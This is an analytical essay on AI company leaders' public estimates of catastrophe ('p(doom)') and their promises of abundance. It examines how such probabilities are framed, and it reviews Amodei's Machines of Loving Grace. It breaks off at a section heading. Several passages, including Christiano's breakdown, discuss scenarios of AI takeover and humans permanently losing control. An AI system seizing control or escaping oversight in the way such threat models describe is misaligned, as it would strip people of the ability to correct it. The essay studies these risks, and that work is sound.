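# Doom probabilities and promises of abundance in AI leaders' public statements

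## What AI leaders have said about catastrophe and abundance

The heads of leading AI companies often describe two futures for the technology. In one, AI causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. In the other, it cures diseases, makes goods plentiful and frees people from having to work. Some leaders attach percentages to these futures. The best-known example comes from a summit that the news outlet Axios held in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, who heads Axios, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his "p(doom)", the chance he gives that AI ends in disaster. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, before giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

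The two figures add up to 100%, so taken literally they exclude a future that is only fairly good, or good for some people and bad for others. But Amodei allowed for such outcomes in the rest of the conversation. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports that he also spoke of white-collar jobs disappearing within one to five years and of double-digit unemployment. He called retraining "better than nothing", expected that government would have to provide for people during the transition, and proposed a tax on AI companies. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) quotes his hedge on the forecast, that "you can't be sure" with a technology moving this fast. Four months earlier, he had said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%.

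Unemployment among a fifth of a country's workers would be a serious harm, but far short of extinction. If the harm lasted, it would be a middle outcome, meaning a long-run result of AI that is neither catastrophe nor abundance for most people. Amodei therefore did talk about the middle that afternoon, but the two percentages people remember do not include it.

### What the terms mean

The "p" in p(doom) stands for probability. A person's doom probability is a judgement, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Speakers use "doom" more loosely. Some mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human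 control over society, so two people who both answer "20%" may have different events in mind. It is unclear what Amodei's 25% covers, and in 2026 he drew back from giving single figures.

Both the fear and the promise usually concern machines more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, commonly means AI that can do most of the tasks humans do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that some experts expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. The fear is that people could not control such a system, or that somebody would use it as a weapon. The hope is that it would solve problems in medicine, energy and manufacturing that have defeated human researchers.

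Abundance is the fullest form of that hope, with goods, health and leisure so plentiful that present scarcities largely end. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told Senator Ted Cruz in March 2025 that tens of billions of robots would make anything or provide any service "for basically next to nothing", and that everyone's standard of living would rise (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). A paired statement is one in which a speaker joins a promise of this kind to a chance or warning of catastrophe.

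### Paired statements, 2015 to 2026

The records behind the famous quotations vary in quality. The oldest quotation comes from Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said on stage at an Airbnb conference that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* printed the remark. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, repeated it along with Altman's view that the US president should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the remark to be at least partly a joke. According to Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, it now circulates without its date or its second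 half, so people mistake an aside from 2015 for a forecast by the head of OpenAI.

Altman's statement of January 2023 has better support. It appears in a machine transcript, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), and in nearly the same words in Bove's *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (2023), which dates the event to 12 January.

Musk gave his 80/20 split on the *All-In* podcast, as reported in Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). He gave a second version a month later at an investment summit in Riyadh, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. In the Cruz transcript, Musk is asked how likely killer robots are to annihilate humanity, and his printed answer, "Likely, maybe 10%", seems to be missing a figure before "maybe". The interviewer in The Economist's *The full-length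 interview with Elon Musk*, from July 2026, recalled the answer as 10 to 20%.

The Lex Fridman Podcast published transcripts of its interviews with the two Google executives: *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, with the head of Google, and *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, with the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, spoke to Fortune for *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton is a Nobel-winning AI researcher who runs no company. He resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks, and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) gives his estimate beside those of Musk and Amodei.

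| Date | Speaker and occasion | The bad half | The good half | Anything between | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman, Airbnb conference | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | "there'll be great companies" | Nothing | Business Insider |
| January 2023 | Altman, StrictlyVC event | "lights out for all of us" | "unbelievable abundance" | Accidental misuse, his greater short-term worry | StrictlyVC |
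| September 2024 | Musk, *All-In* podcast | 20%: "human annihilation" | 80%: "an age of abundance" | A possible "crisis of meaning" | Business Insider |
| October 2024 | Musk, Riyadh summit | 10–20% that it "goes bad" | "most likely going to be great" | Nothing | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 2025 | Musk, Joe Rogan's podcast | "super bad" | "super awesome" | Rules out "something in the middle" | The podcast itself |
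| March 2025 | Musk, Ted Cruz's podcast | Killer robots, probably 10–20% | 80%: "extreme prosperity for all" | Difficulty finding fulfilment | The Singju Post |
| June 2025 | Pichai, Lex Fridman's podcast | Risk "actually pretty high", no number | Faith that humanity will meet the danger | Nothing | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| July 2025 | Hassabis, Lex Fridman's podcast | "definitely non-zero", no number | An end to disease and scarcity | Nothing | Lex Fridman Podcast |
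| September 2025 | Amodei, Axios summit | 25%: "really, really badly" | 75%: "really, really well" | Mass unemployment, government support | Axios; Windows Central |
| July 2026 | Musk, *The Economist* | "not zero" | "an age of amazing abundance" | War or a pandemic could derail it | The Economist |
| August 2026 | Ibrahim, *Fortune* | "not zero" | Declines to forecast | Practical uses, such as cutting industrial waste | Royle |
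| September 2026 | Hinton, in press coverage | 10–20%: human extinction | None | Nothing | Axios |

### Musk's denial of a middle

Musk accounts for five of the twelve entries, and he is the only speaker who says outright that nothing lies between the extremes. On Joe Rogan's podcast in 2025, he expected AI to be "either super awesome or super bad" and ruled out "something in the middle". This is a stronger claim than Amodei's, because a speaker may name only the extremes for brevity, or because an interviewer has asked for a number, and still think outcomes in between are possible.

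Musk's percentages have stayed fairly steady while the event they describe has changed. On *All-In* the bad outcome was annihilation, in Riyadh it was something that "goes bad", and with Cruz it was killer robots within ten years. At a Tesla owners' event in 2025, he gave an 80%, maybe 90%, chance of "awesome" and a 10% chance of a situation "like Terminator", according to the raw transcript in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*. An estimate of a well-defined event should change when the event does, so his steady figures suggest a general level of worry more than a forecast of extinction in particular.

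In other interviews, Musk has also described a future in which people have abundance but lack purpose. This falls short of the "super awesome" outcome, but it isn't annihilation either. On *All-In* he said that people not knowing what to do with themselves was the bigger challenge. Business Insider applies the 20% figure to both this "crisis of meaning" and annihilation, so it is unclear what he meant the number to cover. He similarly told Cruz that goods would be nearly free and the difficulty would be finding fulfilment.

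By 2026 Musk was saying less about catastrophe. At the launch of his chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would "most likely" be good, but that if it were not, he would at least like to be alive to see it (Fortune, 2025). A year later he told The Economist that money "won't matter in 2036". When the interviewer asked whether he still saw a 10–20% chance of the end of humanity, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. He said his philosophy was now to "look on the bright side", because he could see no way to stop AI and robots.

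In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: ‘We Don’t Know if the Models Are Conscious’*, a New York Times interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei wondered whether the distance between the good ending and "some of the subtle bad endings" might be relatively small. If so, some bad futures would closely resemble the good one, and Musk's picture of a scale with two far-apart ends would describe them poorly.

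### Numbers, words and refusals

Of the five speakers who run or have run large AI companies or laboratories (Altman, Musk, Pichai, Hassabis and Amodei), only Musk and Amodei gave percentages in these statements. Press coverage makes giving percentages look more common than it is, because articles tend to collect whatever figures exist. Axios listed Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction alongside Musk's "risk" of up to 20% and Amodei's 25% for things going very badly, although the three estimates are for differently worded events.

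The figures also differ from list to list. Amadori and colleagues, who draw on estimates collected on Wikipedia, put Hinton at 50% and Amodei at 10–25%. Hinton himself told CNN, in a remark that Axios quotes, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling.

Altman has described both outcomes without giving probabilities. In January 2023 his best case included more new knowledge in one year than humanity had gained in 70,000, probes sent to the whole universe, and systems that help people resolve deadlocks. He said it was so good that describing it makes a person sound crazy. He called the bad case "lights out", but said he did not picture an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil" and was more worried in the short term about an accident with a very powerful system. He also expected the arrival of AGI to be blurrier and more gradual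 than people think. In September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic researchers had caused public alarm, he told Axios, in answer to a question about the pace of progress, that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

Amodei also often discusses AI's risks without giving a probability. Fortune (2025) quoted him in August as saying that he warns about risks because "we can have such a good world if we get everything right", which presents the warning as a way to achieve the promised benefits. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he contrasted curing cancer and eradicating tropical diseases with "immense and grave risks", but gave no odds for the benefits or the risks.

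Hassabis declines to put a percentage on doom but still describes both catastrophe and abundance as possible. He told Fridman that a p(doom) figure "would imply a level of precision that is not there", and called the idea a little ridiculous. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, written by a listener, paraphrases him as saying earlier on the *Hard Fork* podcast that nobody knows how great the danger is, since Hinton and another eminent researcher, Yann LeCun, disagree about it, and that putting a probability on it is nonsense. He also told Fridman that there are "huge stakes both ways". AI could end disease, energy shortage and scarcity and then make travel to the stars possible, or it could lead to "these P-Doom scenarios". He concluded by calling for "cautious optimism" and perhaps ten times as much research on the risks.

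Hassabis has since continued to describe both futures without giving a number, in terms no less extreme than before. In December 2025 he said AGI was on the horizon and some of the dangers were already present, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). At Stanford in June 2026 he spoke of "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution" and of a "race to the bottom" among AI laboratories, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) records. The manifesto he published the following month has "the Dawning of a New Age" in its title and calls for a watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

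Ibrahim goes further than Hassabis and declines to predict either catastrophe or abundance. She signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and she still thinks it irresponsible not to discuss that risk. But she told Royle that anything more exact than "not zero" would be guessing, and said of Musk's forecast of a world without money, "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like." LeCun, who heads AMI Labs, also calls any estimate a wild guess, though he adds that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Company leaders who make extreme predictions do not represent the whole field, since Amadori and colleagues also identify a broad group of experts who expect AI to take over many human tasks without ending civilisation or remaking it.

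### What the interviewers asked

In six of the twelve statements, the questioner raised an AI catastrophe before the leader did. VandeHei asked Amodei for his probability of doom. Fridman asked Hassabis and Pichai the same question, calling it ridiculous, and told Pichai his own estimate, 10%, before Pichai answered. Musk was asked on Cruz's podcast about killer robots "annihilating humanity", and *The Economist*'s interviewer read his old percentage back to him. At the StrictlyVC event, an audience member asked Altman for both his best case and his worst case. In Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, an interview that The Singju Post (2026) dates to 6 January 2026, the host asked Musk how to head "towards Star Trek and not Terminator".

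The leaders brought up AI's benefits more often than their interviewers did. When VandeHei asked about doom, Amodei also said how likely things were to go well. Hassabis answered a question about the end of civilisation by listing everything AI might solve. Musk moved from killer robots to a glass that was "80 to 90% full". Pichai is the exception. He argued that all of humanity would unite against the danger if it became high enough, so the risk partly corrects itself. Fridman then suggested that AI might save civilisation from other threats, and Pichai agreed. The shortened version in Axios, in which Pichai is optimistic "but" the underlying risk is high, omits his argument about humanity uniting and makes him sound merely torn.

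Middle outcomes tended to come up when somebody asked about work. On Cruz's podcast, Musk was asked what millions of people would do after losing their jobs, and he spoke of meaning and fulfilment. Amodei talked about retraining and taxes in the same conversation in which he gave his 25% estimate. AI leaders therefore present a choice between catastrophe and abundance partly because the p(doom) question is about a single outcome and invites them to say something reassuring about the rest. This does not explain Musk's remark to Rogan, in which he denied that there is anything in between.

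## What a doom probability counts, and what it leaves over

A doom probability has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies the event, the time horizon, and how people are assumed to act in the meantime. Public statements rarely include all three. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, Axios reported. He specified the event and the deadline, but not what companies and governments would do before then. Amodei gave his 25% without a deadline or conditions, and described the event only as things going "really, really badly".

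### The event

The narrowest event is extinction, in which no humans remain. A wider one is a permanent loss of control, in which AI systems hold power over the future but people may go on living. *Levels of Doom*, an essay from an online forum, calls this "disempowerment" and says the word causes confusion. Some readers assume that it implies extinction. Others already feel they have little power over the world and live well enough, so they don't count it as doom. The distinction matters because an argument that AI systems would probably care enough about humans to keep them alive answers a forecast of extinction, but not a forecast that humans will lose control.

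The choice of event can more than double one person's estimate. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published separate probabilities for several versions of the question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces them. "Powerful AI" here means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | Components |
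|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths from other causes; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

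The three totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is part of both the 22% and the 20%. Subtracting the 20% from the 46% leaves 26%, roughly the chance Christiano gave to futures that are ruined for good but in which most people survive the first ten years. A journalist could have reported his "p(doom)" as 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him. Even this careful breakdown is loose in places, since the 9% for "most humans die" is treated in the last sum as a probability of extinction.

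Around the same time, Christiano told the *Bankless* podcast that there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with "many" or "most" humans dead. Al-Sibai quotes the full remark in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, but the headline gives only the top of the range and calls the event an "apocalypse".

Amodei's wording is much less specific, and journalists interpreted it in different ways. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) took the phrase to cover threats to societal systems and serious misuse of AI as well as existential risks. Windows Central applied the 25% in its headline to job losses and security risks.

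Some evidence supports the broader readings. In the same conversation, Amodei talked about workers losing their jobs to AI and said that allowing American companies to sell chips to China might be the most disastrous national security decision of the presidential term (Axios, 2025). His language was similarly general in 2023, when he guessed that things would "go really well" but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). According to a summary by Stellar Moments, his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers covers economic disruption as well as weapons and rogue AI systems.

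None of this proves that Amodei had unemployment or a lost technological race in mind when he said 25%. If he did, his catastrophe figure already includes some troubled outcomes. On either reading, a mixed future is hard to place as going "really, really badly" or "really, really well". In May 2025, for example, he had described to Axios a world with a cure for cancer, economic growth of 10% a year and a fifth of people out of work.

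### The horizon

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. Suppose the risk were a constant 1% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 53% over 75 years (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). Two people who agree about the yearly risk could give these two different answers if one was thinking about the next decade and the other about their grandchildren's lifetimes.

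The risk from AI is unlikely to be constant over time, since much of the worry concerns the period when superintelligence arrives. A forecast for a fixed period therefore depends on both how dangerous the forecaster thinks superintelligence is and when they expect it to be built. For example, one person might be sure that it will arrive within ten years and think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. Another might think it has a 50% chance of arriving in that time and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. Both would report a 10% risk of extinction over the ten years, although the second person considers the technology twice as dangerous.

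Christiano avoided part of this problem by counting his ten years from the arrival of powerful AI instead of from a calendar date. His figures are therefore more informative about the danger of the technology, but less informative about how soon anyone should worry. They are not directly comparable to Hubinger's estimate, whose ten years began in 2026.

### The complement

The complement of a catastrophe is everything that happens if the catastrophe does not. Its probability is one minus the doom probability, so a 25% chance of catastrophe leaves 75%. That 75% is only the chance of avoiding one kind of outcome. Working out the chance of abundance takes a second estimate, of how likely abundance is if the catastrophe does not happen:

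P(abundance) = (1 − P(catastrophe)) × P(abundance, given no catastrophe)

Suppose the second estimate is 40%. The probability of abundance is then 0.75 × 0.40, or 30%, and the probability of neither catastrophe nor abundance is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. In this example, the outcome that nobody mentioned is the most likely of the three. The table shows how these probabilities change with the second estimate when the doom probability stays at 25%.

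| Chance of abundance if catastrophe is avoided | Catastrophe | Abundance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 40% | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 10% | 25% | 7.5% | 67.5% |

These second estimates are illustrations, not anyone's forecast. Taken literally, Amodei's 25% and 75% correspond to the top row, in which avoiding disaster guarantees a very good result. Musk's division into 20% annihilation and 80% abundance rests on the same assumption. A doom probability given alone, like Hinton's, is consistent with every row.

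The definition of catastrophe also affects how good the remaining outcomes can be. If catastrophe means only extinction, the remaining outcomes include every war, dictatorship and depression that humanity survives, so "really, really well" describes them poorly. A broader definition counts some of those futures as catastrophes, so the remaining outcomes are better. Christiano's numbers give an 80% chance of avoiding mass death, but that includes a 26% chance of futures he regards as irreversibly damaged, which leaves 54% for the rest.

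Those 54 points also include bad futures that are reversible. A reader commenting on Young's page objected to treating "good" and "irreversibly messed up" as the only two possibilities, and gave the example of a dictatorship that AI keeps stable under a single immortal ruler. It might last for thousands of years and then end because the ruler had changed. People living under it would not call it a good future, but it would not be irreversible either.

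### The condition, and Amodei's change of approach

Most stated probabilities of catastrophe also include the speaker's guess about what people will do to prevent one. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, assuming realistic efforts to avoid it. He told a reader that his figure would be more like 50% without any such effort, although he added that "no effort" was hard to define.

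The difference matters for anyone who uses the number to decide whether to act. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If engineers were certain to divert it, the probability of a collision would be close to zero, but they would still need to divert it. For asteroids, an analyst can solve this by estimating the risk without any human response. The commenter sees no clear baseline of AI development without safety work, because AI would not exist without human activity and companies work on controlling their systems partly because customers want products that follow instructions.

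Amodei raised the same issue in September 2026, when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him whether AI could kill all humans and what percentage he would put on it. He did not give a percentage. According to the text of his answer in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he said he used to speak in "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express that there was some chance of things going wrong, though "not all that high". He said that giving a figure of 10% "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", and that he now thought it more useful to ask which paths lead to good and bad results. The chance of something going wrong was "very low" on the right paths, he said, but on the wrong ones it could be higher than a single figure suggests.

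An unconditional probability of catastrophe is the average of the risks on each possible path, weighted by how likely each path is. Suppose there are two equally likely paths, a careful one with a 5% risk of catastrophe and a reckless one with a 45% risk. The average is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45%, or 25%. If governments and companies could raise the chance of taking the careful path to 80%, the average would fall to 13% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45%), even though neither path had become safer.

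A person who thought both paths carried a 25% risk would also report 25%, but would see no benefit in choosing one over the other. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a related warning that "means are misleading" when the underlying probabilities might differ by several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% as a best estimate, but prefers to show the whole range of possible risk levels.

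Amodei's conditional answer is more useful than a bare 25% for deciding what to do. But he did not say how likely the industry is to take the right paths, so a listener cannot tell how much danger he thinks there is now. Cooper had asked about the death of all humans, but Amodei answered about things "going wrong". The 10% in his reply was an example of how people talk, so it doesn't show that he had lowered his earlier 25%.

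He also did not think that slower was always safer. If companies in democratic countries went too slowly, he said, "the wrong people" would control the technology and the risk would be very high again. That makes at least three paths: too fast, too slow and somewhere between. The answer also suited a proposal he was promoting. He gave the interview on the weekend he published an essay asking the industry to slow down, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. This doesn't make his reasoning wrong, and he had already given a conditional warning in January, of civilisation-level damage without quick and intelligent intervention, in the words of Axios.

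Christiano made a more exact conditional statement in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". He gave no percentage, but he named the condition and separated loss of control from mass death, so in those respects his statement is more informative than many numerical estimates.

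### Are the numbers reliable enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They argue that one way to justify a probability to a sceptic is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but that no comparable record exists for extinction caused by AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that a projection from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

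A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Scientists estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact this way, by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has such a theory for AI, where the main uncertainties are technological progress and how people govern it. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a specialist in forecasting methods, put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

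A good record on other questions would not show whose judgement to trust, because a forecaster could have an excellent record and still greatly overestimate rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to establish with confidence that the other forecaster was better.

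Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The two would call someone an optimist only if that person's p(doom) were roughly a thousandth of hers. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Hinton seems to accept part of this criticism, since he calls such estimates gut feelings, though he still gives one.

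Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to give numbers still have beliefs about the risk and act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", a word that different readers will understand differently. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much, since this too is a forecast. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also objects that if the uncertainty is too great to justify restrictions, it is too great for anyone to be confident that restrictions would backfire.

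Hickman illustrates what numbers can add with the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. One person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives the attack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. Another puts the risk at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would raise the risk only to 10.2%. Their figures show that they disagree about the near future as well as the distant one, and events can test their near-term predictions.

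The example contains a mistake. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the total risk the first person started with, so those beliefs cannot all be right. Nobody could have found the error if the person had only said "very unlikely", which supports Hickman's argument for numbers.

Her evidence for accuracy is weaker. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators still published predictions of no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But this forecast covered the coming months, and forecasters can practise on questions of that kind and check their results. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, and this success does not show that anyone can distinguish a 10% chance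 of AI catastrophe from a 25% one.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what governments may do with the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they want forecasters to publish their evidence and reasoning. Hickman thinks the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk that encourages people to make their own estimates, similarly considers one scenario at a time, in this case one where bad AI agents come to control the future. The speaker does this because understanding exactly how a danger would arise makes it easier to find ways to reduce it.

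Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom. They therefore examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside why they might underestimate it. Their principle about the burden of proof concerns when governments may use their power, and someone can accept it without believing that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the danger were negligible. The reader who objected to their confidence about restrictions agrees, but adds that the policies should also be adequate if the danger is high.

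## What the promise of abundance claims

A 75% chance that AI goes "really, really well" means little without a description of what going well would involve. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published eleven months before the Axios summit, describes at length what the world might look like "if everything goes right". He wrote that people took him for a pessimist because he usually talks about risks. He said he focuses on risks partly because market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, and partly because AI companies that talk about wonders sound like propagandists.

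In the same passage, he calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. This resembles the assumption behind his 25/75 split, that avoiding disaster leads to a very good outcome. But much of what he then describes would require more than avoiding disaster.

The word "promise" covers three kinds of claim, which differ in strength. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen, so events can prove it wrong. A conditional possibility is what could happen if certain things go right, so a bad result refutes it only if those things did go right. An aim is what people should work towards, and missing it does not mean that a prediction was wrong. Amodei makes all three kinds of claim and usually indicates which he is making.

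### The country of geniuses

Amodei's forecasts all assume "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it appears. In 2024 he thought it could appear as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The forecasts therefore have no calendar dates, and people would have to agree on when powerful AI arrived before they could declare the forecasts wrong.

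Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Borrowing from economics, he argues that extra intelligence is useless where something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Experiments on living cells take time, data may not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments also slow change. These limits help explain why his confidence varies so much between the five areas he discusses.

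| Area | Main claim | Kind of claim | Amodei's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years | Forecast, given powerful AI | His "basic prediction" |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness over the same period | Forecast, given powerful AI | A guess; he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease |
| Poverty | Growth of 20% a year in developing countries | Aim | A "dream scenario" |
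| Governance | Democracies lead the world and improve | Aim | Success "perhaps not even likely" |
| Work and meaning | A new economic system that supports everyone | Open question | Few clear answers |

### Biology and mental health

Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

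He argues that if a lack of talent is the obstacle, millions of artificial researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts they could work a hundred times as fast, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and animal experiments take months. He does not expect clinical trials to cancel the gain. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

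This is a reasoned case for faster discovery, but the cures he lists are more speculative, and he says he used no rigorous method to choose them. For cancer, he notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and says reductions of 95% or more "seem possible". At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and take about 148 years to fall by 95%. AI would therefore have to do more than produce a century of progress at the present rate in a decade.

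He also suggests that human lifespan could double to 150 years, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing children's deaths, whereas another doubling would require slowing ageing. He adds that ten years might be too short to tell whether the effort had succeeded.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain. He guesses that researchers could find cures or very effective treatments for depression, schizophrenia, addiction and most other mental illnesses, and could relieve everyday problems such as anxiety or poor concentration. He is less certain about conditions that involve brain structure, such as psychopathy.

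### Poverty, democracy and work

Amodei is more confident that AI can invent new technologies than that it can reduce inequality and bring economic growth, because economies depend heavily on human behaviour and institutions. He names corruption as a particular obstacle. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones.

He guesses that perhaps half the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His aim for incomes is that developing economies grow by 20% a year, with half of the growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He stresses that this is "not what happens by default".

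Even that scenario would leave large income gaps for a long time. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. At 20% annual growth, the African figure would reach about $5,000 after five years, $12,400 after ten, and today's American level after about 20. If American incomes meanwhile grew by 10% a year, catching up would take about 42 years, and the gap in dollars would more than double in the first decade. Amodei says that those who are behind will not fully catch up, at least in the first few years.

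He is more hopeful about inequality within rich countries, where markets tend to make new technologies cheaper and voters can demand access to them. But he worries that some people will refuse the technologies that would help them most, and that this could create a "dystopian underclass".

He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict and would make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. He also suggests ways AI could improve courts and public services, but says these ideas may be "unrealistically utopian".

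Amodei discusses work most briefly, which he attributes to a lack of clear answers. He thinks people could find meaning in relationships and difficult projects even if AI did everything better. He worries more about how they would earn a living. At first, workers might do well, because if AI handled 90% of a job, they could concentrate on the remaining 10% and produce far more. Eventually AI would become so cheap and capable that this would stop working, and society would need a different economic system. He suspects that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be only a small part of the answer, and he says exploitative or dystopian arrangements are also possible.

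A very good future for most people would need several of the five areas to go well together, so the chance of abundance depends partly on how the areas are linked. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity avoids catastrophe and that each area then has an 80% chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 33% (0.8⁵) if they are independent, and 80% if success in one guarantees success in the rest. Amodei thinks that better health and education would strengthen democracy, which would put the chance somewhere between these two figures.

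### The promises of Altman, Musk and Hassabis

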